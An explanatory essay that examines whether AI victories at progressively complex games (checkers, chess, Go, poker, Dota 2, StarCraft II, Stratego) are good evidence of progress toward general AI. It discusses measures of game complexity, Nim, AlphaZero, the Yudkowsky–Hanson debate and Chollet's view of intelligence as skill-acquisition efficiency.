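# Is AI's success at games with more and more degrees of freedom good evidence of progress toward general AI?

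## What is the claim about games and general AI?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have written programs to play games since the 1950s, and wins over the best human players have long served as a public measure of the field's progress. Programs reached that level at checkers and chess in the 1990s, at Go in 2016, and at poker and team video games soon afterwards. Some people see these games as a series in which each one offers more choices, hides more information or takes longer to play than the one before, and they think each win brings general AI closer. General AI (also called artificial general intelligence, or AGI) means a system that can do or learn most of the intellectual tasks people can, including tasks it was not built for.

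Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX and a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, made the claim in a debate with Alibaba's chairman, Jack Ma, in Shanghai on 29 August 2019 (Reuters, *Tesla's Musk and Alibaba's Ma meet for the first time in Shanghai*, 2019). Musk said AI advances by "solving things with increasing degrees of freedom", first checkers, then chess, then Go, and that reality has the most. He concluded that AI would overtake people, guaranteeing that they "will be far, far surpassed in every single way", according to Novet's (2019) report for CNBC. Ma disagreed and, according to GeekWire, called it "stupid" to think machines are smarter than people because a program wins at Go, comparing this to dwelling on the fact that a car is faster than a runner.

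"Degrees of freedom" comes from mechanics, where it means the number of independent quantities needed to describe a system: one for a door on its hinge, six for a brick in mid-air. Musk uses it more loosely, for how many different things can happen or be done. In a later post, from about 2024, which Chessdom's *Elon Musk* reprints, he wrote that chess has "a tiny number of degrees of freedom compared to reality". He was replying to Toby Pohlen, a founder of Musk's company xAI, who had remarked that the chess program Stockfish plays strong moves that look like blunders to people. Musk listed what chess lacks: more than 64 squares, a "fog of war" that hides part of the map, a "tech tree" through which players unlock new tools, varied terrain, varied starting positions, and any way to invent a new piece in mid-game. In Shanghai he had used the idea to show how far AI had come, rather than how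 far chess is from life, but both uses assume a single scale with reality at the far end.

### How games became a yardstick

Musk was following an older habit of using games to learn about intelligence. McCarthy (1989), a founder of AI research, credited the saying that chess is the "Drosophila" of AI to the Soviet computer scientist Alexander Kronrod. Drosophila is the fruit fly on which geneticists worked out much of what they know about heredity. They used it because it breeds fast, is cheap to keep, and passes on its traits by rules that hold for other animals. The historian Ensmenger, in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, explains that chess was likewise familiar and fairly simple, and that researchers hoped work on it would yield valid knowledge about more complex systems. The later claim about games and general AI also depends on what researchers learn from games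 being true of something else.

Arthur Samuel coined the term "machine learning" and first used the technique in his 1959 checkers program, according to the Computer History Museum's *AI and Play, Part 2*. A machine learning program works out its rules from data, whereas older programs used rules written by a programmer.

DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, set out to build general AI and made games central to its plan. Its founders chose Atari video games of the 1970s as a manageable first project. Co-founder Demis Hassabis told Fast Company Middle East that the system took months to win a single point at *Pong*, later won a game 21–0, and could play all the Atari games after "another year or so". During the Go match of March 2016, he described games as a testbed for algorithmic ideas and an efficient way to find out "how far they scale" (Fortune, 2016). In a later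 interview, O’Reilly's *Chapter 8. DEMIS HASSABIS*, he called games "just our training domain" for general algorithms meant for real-world problems. DeepMind now uses *EVE Online*, a space game that thousands of people play in one shared world, to study lasting memory and long-range planning, according to *EVE Online Puts the Hardest Part of “Living Games” to the Test* (Scarr, 2026).

OpenAI reasoned similarly about Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. When its program beat a leading professional at a one-against-one version in August 2017, Greg Brockman, then its chief technology officer, called the win "a step toward building more general systems" that could learn messy real-world work such as surgery. Musk called the game "vastly more complex" than chess and Go in a post (both remarks are quoted in GeekWire, 2017). *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep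 Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021), the team's full account, opens by describing games as "stepping stones" toward advanced real-world challenges.

A more careful version of the yardstick appeared in January 2017 on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum about AI and reasoning. The page, mirrored as GreaterWrong's *Stages*, proposed measuring progress toward AGI by the number of games that the best current AI can play "generally". It explicitly ruled out the easier count of games for which somebody has built a narrow program.

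The main wins in Musk's series, with the poker and video-game results that belong beside them, run as follows.

| Game | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 1994 | Chinook, a University of Alberta program, took the world title when the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew through illness |
| Chess | 1997 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov |
| Go | 2016 | DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol |
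| Poker | 2017 | Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em |
| StarCraft II | 2019 | DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals in matches shown in January and reached the top league, Grandmaster, by October |
| Dota 2 | April 2019 | OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none |

### The terms of the argument

The *action space* is the set of moves open to a player at one moment. Berner and colleagues give its size as about 35 valid moves on a typical turn in chess and about 250 in Go. OpenAI Five chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions at each step, depending on which character it controlled.

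*Hidden information* is anything that matters to the outcome but that a player cannot see. Chess and Go have none, because both players see the whole board. In poker, players cannot see their opponents' cards. A Dota 2 team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, and has to infer what the other team is doing elsewhere.

The *horizon* is the number of decisions, or the amount of time, between an action and the result used to judge it. Berner and colleagues put a game of chess at about 80 moves and a game of Go at about 150. A Dota 2 match takes about 45 minutes, in which OpenAI Five acted roughly 20,000 times. A team's decision to avoid a fight in the fifth minute may determine who wins in the fortieth, and it is hard to tell afterwards which of the thousands of choices led to the win.

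Most of the later systems in the table used *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to reward. A long horizon makes this difficult, because when a reward comes only at the end, it is hard to tell which actions led to it. The Dota 2 team therefore added smaller rewards during the game, such as for collecting resources, and found that these mattered for successful training.

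In *self-play*, a system trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. OpenAI Five played its latest version in 80% of its training games and older versions in the other 20%. The opponent improves along with the system, so it never stays too weak to learn from. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) points out that a program that learns from a collection of human games can only be as good as that collection, while in self-play the data improves as the player does. In a month, the company's one-against-one program went from barely matching a high-ranked player to beating top professionals.

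*Transfer* is when training on one task improves performance on another. It is near if the tasks are alike, as when practice at one card game helps with a second, and far if they are not, as when practice at a card game helps with negotiating a lease. Every winner in the table was a *specialised agent*, a system built or trained for one game and tested on that game. *General-purpose models*, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, are trained mainly on text and images, and people use them for many kinds of task. Musk moved his own challenge from specialised agents to general-purpose models on 25 November 2025, when he proposed that Grok 5 play the best human League of Legends team, as VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok* reports.

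People also disagree about what "general" should mean. The definition above is based on the range of tasks a system can do or learn. The ARC Prize, which runs a well-known set of reasoning puzzles for AI, defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. This definition comes from the researcher François Chollet, who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks are from earlier ones. By his measure, a program that plays superbly after an enormous amount of practice may not count as very intelligent.

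### Four premises

Musk gave a slogan, and neither he nor Hassabis nor Brockman set the reasoning out in steps. Written out, it needs at least these:

1. The games stand in an order, from fewer degrees of freedom to more.
2. AI has won them in that order.
3. Winning takes abilities that are not specific to the game.
4. The real world lies at the far end of the same order.

From these it is meant to follow that each win brings general AI closer.

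The first premise requires a single measure of freedom, or several that agree. Action space, hidden information and horizon are different quantities, and a game can be high on one and low on another. Poker in its simplest betting form lets a player only fold, call or raise, but the most important cards are hidden, whereas Go has hundreds of possible moves and no hidden information. Ranking the two by freedom requires a rule for weighing the number of choices against the amount of hidden information, and that rule can't be based on when AI won at each game. Musk's own list of what chess lacks includes both board size and the possibility of inventing new pieces, and no obvious unit measures both.

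The second premise depends on a common standard for a win. Chinook took its title from a champion who had fallen ill, and OpenAI Five played a version of Dota 2 with 17 of the 117 characters. The premise also depends on the order of the wins being due to the games themselves. Laboratories choose which games to work on, so if they worked seriously on Go only after AI had won at chess, and on video games only after Go, the dates partly reflect where money and attention went. Evidence that people tried the freer games early and failed would strengthen the premise, while any game of little freedom that AI long failed to win despite serious effort would weaken it.

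The argument depends mostly on the third premise, in which "abilities" is ambiguous. It can mean skills that are useful almost anywhere, such as looking ahead, guessing what an opponent is hiding and giving up a gain now for a larger one later, or skills specific to one game, such as memorised chess openings. For the premise to hold, winning has to depend heavily on the general skills, and the program has to have them in a form it can use outside the game. A program might plan well in chess with machinery that accepts only chess positions as input. A match result can't show whether a program's skills transfer, because the winning moves look the same either way, so the program has to be tested on another task.

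The fourth premise treats the difference between a game and the world as one of degree. Games have a fixed list of legal moves, a rule that decides who won, and the chance to start again any number of times. The premise holds only if real work also has these features or AI can manage without them. Musk supports the claim, but his post on chess casts doubt on this premise. He wrote that someone close to checkmate in reality may still "vaporize the opponent's king with lasers from space", meaning that in life the players can change which game they are playing. Kasparov considers games closed systems, unlike most of life.

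Even if all four are granted, the argument shows that AI is getting closer to general AI but not how close it is. Go may be a large step beyond chess, and Dota 2 a large step beyond Go, with nearly all of the progress toward general AI still to be made. A forecast would require knowing the size of the steps, including those that remain, as well as their order.

### Two readings of the conclusion

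On a weak reading, "each win brings general AI closer" can mean that the wins show researchers have better methods for making a machine learn. These methods can handle larger action spaces, more hidden information and longer horizons, perhaps with less hand-coded knowledge of the game. Hassabis's talk of testbeds fits this reading, as does Berner and colleagues' conclusion from the match against Team OG that self-play reinforcement learning can reach superhuman performance on a difficult task. That conclusion is about a training method, and it would hold even if the trained program could do nothing except play Dota 2.

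The strong reading is that the systems themselves are becoming general, so the program that wins at Dota 2 is closer than the program that won at chess to being able to do anything a person can. Musk's phrase "in every single way" fits this reading. Brockman's remark about surgery could fit either reading, because a step toward building more general systems might be an improvement only in the method.

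The weak and strong readings need different evidence. The weak reading gains support when a team uses a known method to train a new agent from scratch on a new game with more freedom, and the agent wins. The strong reading needs the same agent to do well at something new, using what it has already learned. A laboratory could keep passing the first test for years and end up with a hundred champion agents that can each play only one of a hundred games well. The count that the LessWrong page ruled out would then be a hundred, while the count it proposed would be one.

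That page also noted that methods current in 2017 seemed to work for many games, and that it was reasonable to expect them to work for more. But it argued that at least one of three things had to be true: those methods would yield an AGI as soon as they yielded a single AI that could play any game, they would never yield such an AI, or such an AI would still not be an AGI. The strong reading fails if the second or third is true.

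## Can a game's degrees of freedom be measured, and do they track difficulty?

Ranking games by freedom requires counting what can happen in each one, and there are several ways to count. Tic-tac-toe, for example, has 5,478 legal positions (arrangements of noughts and crosses that can come up in play) but 255,168 possible games, because players can reach the same position by making the same moves in a different order. The number of possible games is the size of the *game tree*, a diagram that begins at the opening position and branches at every move.

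Nobody can list the whole tree of a larger game, so researchers estimate its size as *b* to the power *d*, where *b* is the average number of legal moves per turn and *d* is the number of turns. Berner and colleagues use 35 moves and 80 turns for chess, which gives 35⁸⁰, or about 10¹²³ (a 1 followed by 123 zeros). Their figures for Go, which assume 150 turns, give about 10³⁶⁰. Because *d* is the exponent, a modest change in the length of the game changes the estimate enormously. Another common estimate of 211 turns for Go raises the result to about 10⁵⁰⁵.

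Games with hidden information also need a count of *information sets*, which are groups of situations that look identical to the player whose turn it is. A poker player, for example, can't tell whether the opponent holds two aces or a seven and a two, and so has to choose one way of playing that covers both. In two-player Texas hold'em, each information set contains 1,225 situations before any shared cards appear, one for each hand the opponent might hold. Once all five shared cards are on the table, it contains 990. In *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, Johanson (2013) calculated exact totals for the two-player no-limit games at a yearly contest between poker programs. The largest had about 6.3 × 10¹⁶⁴ game states and 6.4 × 10¹⁶¹ information sets. Johanson counts each full sequence of deals and bets as a separate state, so these totals should be compared with the sizes of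 the chess and Go game trees, not with the number of positions in those games.

For video games, researchers usually give only the number of choices at each step and the number of steps. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) puts the choices open to DeepMind's AlphaStar at about 10²⁶ per step, over thousands of actions in a game of about ten minutes. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) gives the most careful figure for checkers, 5 × 10²⁰ positions.

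The table adds backgammon and Stratego to Musk's series. Stratego is a board wargame in which players can't see the ranks of each other's pieces. The tree sizes, except the one for poker, come from multiplying out the two columns to their right. Cells without a named source contain rough standard estimates.

| Game | AI success | Legal positions | Game tree | Choices per step | Steps per game | Main source |
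|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 1992 | 10²⁰ | 10¹³² | 250 | 55 | |
| Checkers | 1994 | 5 × 10²⁰ | 10³¹ | 3 | 70 | Schaeffer and colleagues (positions) |
| Chess | 1997 | 10⁴⁴ to 10⁴⁷ | 10¹²³ | 35 | 80 | Berner and colleagues (choices, steps) |
| Go | 2016 | 10¹⁷⁰ | 10³⁶⁰ | 250 | 150 | Berner and colleagues (choices, steps) |
| Two-player no-limit poker | 2017 | no separate count | 6 × 10¹⁶⁴ | up to about 20,000 | a few per hand | Johanson |
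| StarCraft II | 2019 | no count | 10²⁶⁰⁰⁰ per thousand actions | 10²⁶ | thousands | Vinyals and colleagues |
| Dota 2 (one character's choices) | 2019 | no count | 10⁷⁸⁰⁰⁰ to 10⁹⁸⁰⁰⁰ | 8,000 to 80,000 | 20,000 | Berner and colleagues |
| Stratego | 2025 | 10¹¹⁵ | 10⁵¹⁰ | 22 | 381 | |

Some of these numbers depend as much on how the counting is done as on the game itself. In 2010 the poker contest raised players' starting money from $400 to $20,000 and the compulsory opening bet (the big blind) from $2 to $100. In both versions a player starts with 200 times the big blind, so the strategy is nearly the same, but players betting in whole dollars could now choose from up to 20,000 bet sizes instead of a few hundred. By Johanson's count, the number of information sets rose from about 10⁴⁸ to about 10¹⁶¹. Johanson notes that a program with $20,000 to bet gains little from distinguishing a $101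 bet from a $99 one, and that programs cope by treating similar bets as the same. The change multiplied the number of information sets by about 10¹¹³ but perhaps made the game only slightly harder.

The video-game figures have the same weakness. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, or about 81,000 frames in a 45-minute match. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, which gives the 20,000 steps. If it had acted on every frame, the exponent in the table would be four times as large for the same game. AlphaStar's figure of 10²⁶ choices per step is so large because a single action specifies an order, any subset of the player's units to carry it out, a target, and the moment of the next action. OpenAI's team described actions more coarsely and left out a few items that let a player control several units at once. StarCraft II has 10²¹ times as many choices per step as Dota 2 mostly because the two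 teams defined an action differently.

### Nim, which is both enormous and easy

Even an agreed way to count degrees of freedom would not settle whether games with more of them are harder. In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more objects from any one heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. Ten heaps of up to a million objects each allow about 10⁶⁰ positions, far more than chess. If every heap starts with a million objects, the first player has ten million possible moves, and the game lasts ten million turns if both players take one object at a time.

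Perfect play nevertheless takes only a short calculation, known since 1901. The player writes the heap sizes in binary, one above another, and records a 1 for each column with an odd number of ones and a 0 for each of the others. The result is the *nim-sum*, which programmers call the exclusive-or of the heap sizes. A player who faces a nonzero nim-sum can win by making it zero, while one who faces zero loses against perfect play.

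Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101 in binary. Their nim-sum is 010, so the player to move can win, and the winning move is to take two objects from the heap of 3. That leaves 1, 4 and 5, with a nim-sum of 000. The opponent's next move changes exactly one heap, which makes the nim-sum nonzero, and the first player can always return it to zero. An empty table has a nim-sum of zero, so the player who keeps restoring zero takes the last object. With ten heaps of a million objects, the sum has 20 columns and is still easy to do on paper.

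The rule makes Nim easy for anyone who knows it, but a program that has to discover it can struggle. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, built a Nim player in the style of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, a search looks ahead from the promising moves, and self-play supplies the training data. Their boards had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 objects and so on. The program played well only with fewer than ten heaps, and adjusting the training settings made little difference. At ten heaps, the largest holds 19 objects and the game has about 3.7 billion positions, less than a thousandth as many as Connect Four. The method that reached superhuman play at Go, which has 10¹⁷⁰ positions, failed at a game with far fewer positions than checkers.

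Zhou and Riis attribute the difficulty to parity, whether a number is odd or even. A player who can't see one corner of a chessboard can still judge fairly well who is ahead, but in Nim, hiding one heap may make this impossible, because a single object can turn a won position into a lost one. Neural networks normally improve by starting from rough patterns that are right more often than not, and Nim has none. On larger boards the network's estimates were no better than guesses, so self-play had no reliable estimates to learn from.

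Showing the network earlier positions can help. In *NIM*, a demonstration page from Queen Mary University of London, a network that sees only the current position stays near chance, while one that also sees the previous position can learn to undo whatever the opponent's last move did to the nim-sum. Seeing earlier positions was not enough for Chomp, a related game in which players bite pieces off a chocolate bar. Kong, Ram and Yu found in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* that their Chomp program still made mistakes when it saw earlier positions, and that it played whole games perfectly on a 10-by-11 board only after they added a perfect player's moves to its training. A game's difficulty therefore depends on the method and on what the player sees, as well as on the rules.

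### Beating people and solving the game

People also mean different things when they say that AI has "won" a game. Most often they mean that a program beat the best human players. *Solving* a game means establishing the result when neither side makes a mistake, and Schaeffer and colleagues describe three levels of solution. A game is ultra-weakly solved when the result is known but not how to achieve it, as with Hex on large boards. It is weakly solved when a strategy that achieves the result from the starting position is also known, and strongly solved when the result is known for every position that can arise.

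Checkers is weakly solved, and perfect play leads to a draw. The proof took from 1989 to 2007, with a break of several years. Schaeffer's team worked backwards from the end of the game to compute the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. Then they searched forwards from the start until the lines of play needed for the proof reached that database. The forward search looked at roughly 10¹⁴ positions, about one in five million of the game's total. It could skip the rest because proving that a side can hold the draw requires only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves.

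Chinook, the same group's checkers program, was much stronger than any human by 1996, before checkers had been solved. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 without a solution to chess, and the checkers proof came in 2007. The familiar order, checkers and then chess, is the order in which programs beat the best human players.

A game's size is also a poor guide to whether people can solve it. Go-Moku, or five in a row, has about 10¹⁰⁵ positions on a 15-by-15 board, yet researchers solved it years before checkers. Schaeffer and colleagues explain this by distinguishing *space complexity*, the size of the search, from *decision complexity*, the difficulty of choosing correct moves. Go-Moku is large, but good moves are easy to find. Musk's argument needs something like decision complexity, and there is no formula for calculating that from a game's rules.

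Theoretical computer science measures difficulty more strictly, by how fast the work of perfect play grows as the board gets bigger. Checkers, chess and Go all belong to the same class, in which the work grows exponentially, if boards can be any size and the rules of chess and Go are slightly adjusted. This measure therefore doesn't rank one above another, although AI beat the best humans at them in 1994, 1997 and 2016 respectively.

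### Did the games fall in order?

The eight games in the table form 28 pairs. Excluding the pair of StarCraft II and Dota 2, which fell in the same year, leaves 27. In 22 of those, the game with the smaller tree fell first, so the ordering premise has some basis. In the other five, the game with the larger tree fell first: backgammon before checkers and chess, Go before poker, and both video games before Stratego. Two of the 22 depend on the stakes chosen for the poker contest. With the coarser bets of 2009, no-limit poker has about 10⁵¹ states, fewer than the trees of chess and backgammon, and the count drops to 20 of 27.

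Other measures, such as moves per turn and game length, track difficulty less well. Stratego offers about 22 moves per turn, fewer than any other game in the table except checkers, but AI mastered it last. A hand of poker takes only a few decisions, yet AI mastered poker after Go.

Hidden information tracks difficulty better for the later games in the series. A poker player has at most 1,225 opposing hands to consider. In Stratego, the opponent's 40 pieces can start in about 1.4 × 10³³ arrangements, and a player identifies them mainly by attacking them or being attacked. But Scrabble players can't see each other's tiles, and Schaeffer and colleagues listed a Scrabble program, Maven, as superhuman in 2007, nine years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go, which has no hidden information.

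Stratego is hard to reconcile with the idea that games get harder for AI as their degrees of freedom increase, because AI beat the Dota 2 world champions more than six years before it surpassed the top Stratego players. Earlier efforts at Stratego had cost millions of dollars and still fallen short of those players, according to Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*. Their own program, Ataraxos, went far past that level for a few thousand dollars. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* records its match against a four-time world champion, which it won with 15 wins, four draws and one loss. It played a fixed strategy throughout, so Niemeijer could look for weaknesses from game to game without the program adapting. This success came from new methods for self-play and for looking ahead when much of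 the board is hidden, with no change in the number of positions in Stratego.

Even where the dates follow size, faster computers may be the reason. The checkers team took seven years, ending in 1996, to build its database of positions with up to eight pieces. In 2001 it rebuilt the database in a month. When machines improve at that rate, computers will tend to succeed later at games that need more computation, whether or not those games call for more general abilities. The 22 pairs fit this explanation as well as they fit Musk's.

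The dates also mix different standards of winning. AlphaStar's rating put it above 99.8% of ranked human players, but that rating came from anonymous online games. Vinyals and colleagues point out that such games do not directly measure how well AlphaStar would do against opponents who played it repeatedly and learned its habits. Ataraxos did face that stricter test. By that standard, StarCraft II's place in the order is less certain.

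### What researchers expected

If a game's degrees of freedom were a good guide to its difficulty, experts should have been able to use them to predict when AI would succeed at each game. In 2016, AI researchers answered a survey about several game milestones, and a 2020 review compared some of their answers with what happened.

| Milestone | Median date for a 50% chance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
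| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | In 2019 a program beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em |
| Play Angry Birds at human level | 2020 | Not reached by the 2020 review |
| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games, with no game-specific knowledge | 2026 | In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 games of the standard set |

The poker forecast was about right, although no program entered the tournament itself, where tables seat nine or ten and luck plays a large part. The date forecast for Atari has now arrived, and it was about six years too late. There are hundreds of Atari games besides the 57, but researchers had picked 50 of those at random from a longer list, so the set was probably not unusually easy. The survey also asked about StarCraft, and AlphaStar nearly met the criteria in that question in 2019.

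Three dates are too few to judge the respondents' forecasting, since events given a 50% chance of happening by a certain date should miss it half the time. But the respondents did get one order wrong. They expected AI to master Angry Birds about six years before the Atari set, and it mastered the Atari set first. In Angry Birds, a player fires a few birds from a slingshot at a pile of blocks, so each level involves only a handful of decisions and no hidden information. But each shot depends on predicting how the pile will collapse, and a program can't try every shot before choosing one. The game also drew far less money than StarCraft or Dota 2, which may be a large part of why AI didn't master it first.

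### Inferring difficulty from results

Another approach is to stop looking at the rules and ask which systems succeed. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, argue that the size of a video game would not help much in judging its difficulty, and borrow a technique from school examinations. *Item response theory* estimates the difficulty of each exam question from the pattern of who got it right. Here each game is a question and each AI system is a candidate. The chance that a system succeeds at a game is

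1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's ability, *b* is the game's difficulty and *a* is its *discrimination*. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Discrimination is how sharply the game separates stronger systems from weaker ones. If *a* is 2, a system whose ability is one point above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time. If *a* is 0.2 it succeeds 55% of the time, and the result says little about how good the system is. Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties in advance, so the procedure starts with a guess at the abilities, fits the difficulties to it, uses those to improve the abilities, and repeats until the numbers settle.

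Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo applied this to about 40 learning methods on 49 Atari games, counting a score at or above the human level as a success. They did the same for 23 programs in a competition built around unfamiliar video games. Of the 41 Atari games they could fit, 37 had positive discrimination, meaning that better systems did better at them, and four had negative discrimination. *Tennis* came out as the hardest game, so success at it would have looked the most impressive by difficulty alone, but weaker systems tended to do better at it than stronger ones. A likely reason is that a player who never serves avoids heavy losses, so a system could get a respectable score by hardly playing.

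Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge that the method's numbers depend on which systems and games are in the sample. They had to leave out seven Atari games because every system failed at them, and *Krull* because every system succeeded. Two years later, Agent57 passed the human baseline on all eight. A game that no system has yet won gets no difficulty score, so the method can't measure how far away the next milestone is.

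The ordering premise has a worse problem. If a hard game is defined as one that few systems can win, the claim that AI won the hard games later is uninformative, because it follows largely from the definition.

Discrimination is more useful to Musk's argument, because it links success at one game to success at others. A game with an immense game tree could still have low discrimination, and winning it would be weak evidence of ability at anything else. But researchers can only estimate discrimination from systems that have each attempted many games, and Deep Blue, Libratus and OpenAI Five each played only one.

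## When does winning a game count as evidence of general ability?

Even a win by a program that plays only one game may be evidence that something is general. That something is the *trained agent* (the finished program that plays the match) on the strong reading of the argument from games, and the *training method* on the weak reading. It could also be the *engineers' know-how*, which is general if lessons from building one system help people build quite different ones.

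Deep Blue did poorly on all three counts. It could play only chess, and it judged positions by rules that its programmers had tuned for chess. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that the know-how had little use elsewhere either, because researchers had learned how to build a chess machine and could apply that only to similar board games. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) make the same criticism of chess research as a whole in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*. But they also describe the learning algorithm in Samuel's checkers program as arguably the first reinforcement learning algorithm, and researchers later used reinforcement learning to train AlphaGo and OpenAI Five. Know-how from a game can therefore be useful well beyond that game, though it may take decades to find out whether it will be.

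### One method, three agents

AlphaZero shows how a general method can produce specialised agents. Earlier chess programs such as Stockfish judged positions by hand-made features, like pawn structure and king safety, and searched ahead with many chess-specific tricks. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) replaced these with a neural network and a general-purpose search.

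The network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search then explores lines of play, favouring moves that have a high probability, lead to positions with good estimates and have been tried few times. The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so training moves the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to how the games ended. A better network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats. Training starts with random numbers in the network and no information about the game except its rules.

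DeepMind used the same network design and nearly the same settings for AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go. It adjusted the amount of random noise that makes the program try unusual moves, and encoded each game's board and moves from its rules. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours of training and the champion shogi program, Elmo, in under two. At Go it took eight hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. Training was this fast largely because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were generating practice games. The fully trained programs then played matches of 100 games.

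| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days' training | 60 | 0 | 40 |

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, calls AlphaZero the first demonstration that a program can be both general and strong. This is true of the training method but not of the trained networks, because Silver and colleagues trained a separate one for each game, starting from random weights. The shogi network gained nothing from the chess network's training, although the two games are similar, and the chess network could not play Go.

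AlphaZero needs exact rules to simulate future moves, and it assumes that both players see the whole board. A program modeled on AlphaZero failed at Nim with ten heaps, even though Nim meets both conditions.

### What Yudkowsky and Hanson saw in AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published two months before AlphaZero, learned Go by playing only against itself. It reopened an argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the economist Robin Hanson. In 2008 they had debated "foom", the idea that one AI project could improve so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought that a better basic design could bring large gains in many fields at once. Hanson thought that ability comes mainly from a large stock of specific knowledge and tools, which many companies build up gradually and sell to one another.

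In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted the program as evidence for his side. It used none of the Go knowledge humans had built up over centuries, yet played better than the versions that did. A single laboratory had built it from a simple design, without needing parts from specialist suppliers. And Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to far above human level in about two years. Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI", but argued that if progress had to be slow and confined to one field at a time, Go should not have advanced this way.

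Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool. Computer science already had many of these, such as methods for sorting lists and for fitting a line to data. They far outdo people at particular jobs in many fields. Software that handles a broad range of work usually combines such tools with a mass of detail, and most of the effort goes into managing the detail. One more tool is therefore weak evidence about whether a few simple tools will be enough for such work. Hanson thought the complexity of the strongest broad systems would be better evidence.

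Hanson and Yudkowsky hardly disagreed about the trained agent, which could only play Go, but they disagreed about how far the success of a simple method in one game should change expectations about the whole economy. AlphaGo Zero seems weak evidence on that question, because Go has exact rules and allows unlimited practice, so a program can do without human knowledge there more easily than almost anywhere else. General-purpose models are closer to the evidence Hanson asked for, and they give each man some support. Fairly simple designs now cover a huge range of tasks, and Yudkowsky has since written that even he was surprised by how little complexity this took. But those models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge better than AlphaGo Zero's blank start does.

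### How to buy skill

We can reasonably infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using abilities that would also be useful for other things. Chollet argues that the same inference fails for machines, because their developers can give them skill in ways that are not open to people.

Prior knowledge can make a program good at a task without giving it general ability. If an engineer works out the answer to an IQ test question and writes it into a program, the program will pass, but the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. Unlimited practice can also produce skill without general ability. Chollet describes a program that is little more than a table of situations, each stored with a good action. In a new situation, the program looks up the most similar one in the table. Given enough entries, Chollet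 argues, it could play any video game for which developers can generate unlimited data. More entries would make it play better but would not help it with any other task.

Go has far too many positions for a table to cover, so AlphaZero must do more than look up near matches. Chollet calls what it does *local generalisation*, the ability to handle new situations within a known task, and distinguishes it from the ability to take on new tasks. The lookup-table example shows only that high skill at a game doesn't prove the broader ability.

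AlphaZero had little prior knowledge but a great deal of practice. For each game it learned, it trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion positions in total. A person who looked at one position a second for 16 hours a day would need 136 years to see them all.

More computing power also makes a program play better. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) examines AlphaGo's 5–0 win over the European champion, Fan Hui. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than had been reported for any earlier Go program. On 48 processors and one graphics processor, it was only slightly stronger than the best of its predecessors. Additional hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, roughly the gap between amateur and professional. (On this scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent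 should win about three games in four.) Comparing AlphaGo on a huge cluster with older programs on small machines therefore doesn't separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of more hardware.

Brundage wanted to make the same allowance for data and effort. AlphaGo had learned from a large collection of human games, and its team of 15 to 20 included experts in computer Go. He still thought the win showed that the method improved reliably with more hardware and data. He also said in advance that people should consider the method more general if it reached comparable play from self-play alone, or if the same kind of networks reached superhuman play at other games. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero achieved both within two years, which makes them better evidence of a general method than the original win.

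### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet's answer to the problem of bought skill is to count its price. His measure of how efficiently a system acquires skills divides the result by the prior knowledge and practice that went into it. In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the measure is the average over all the tasks, weighted by how much people value each one.

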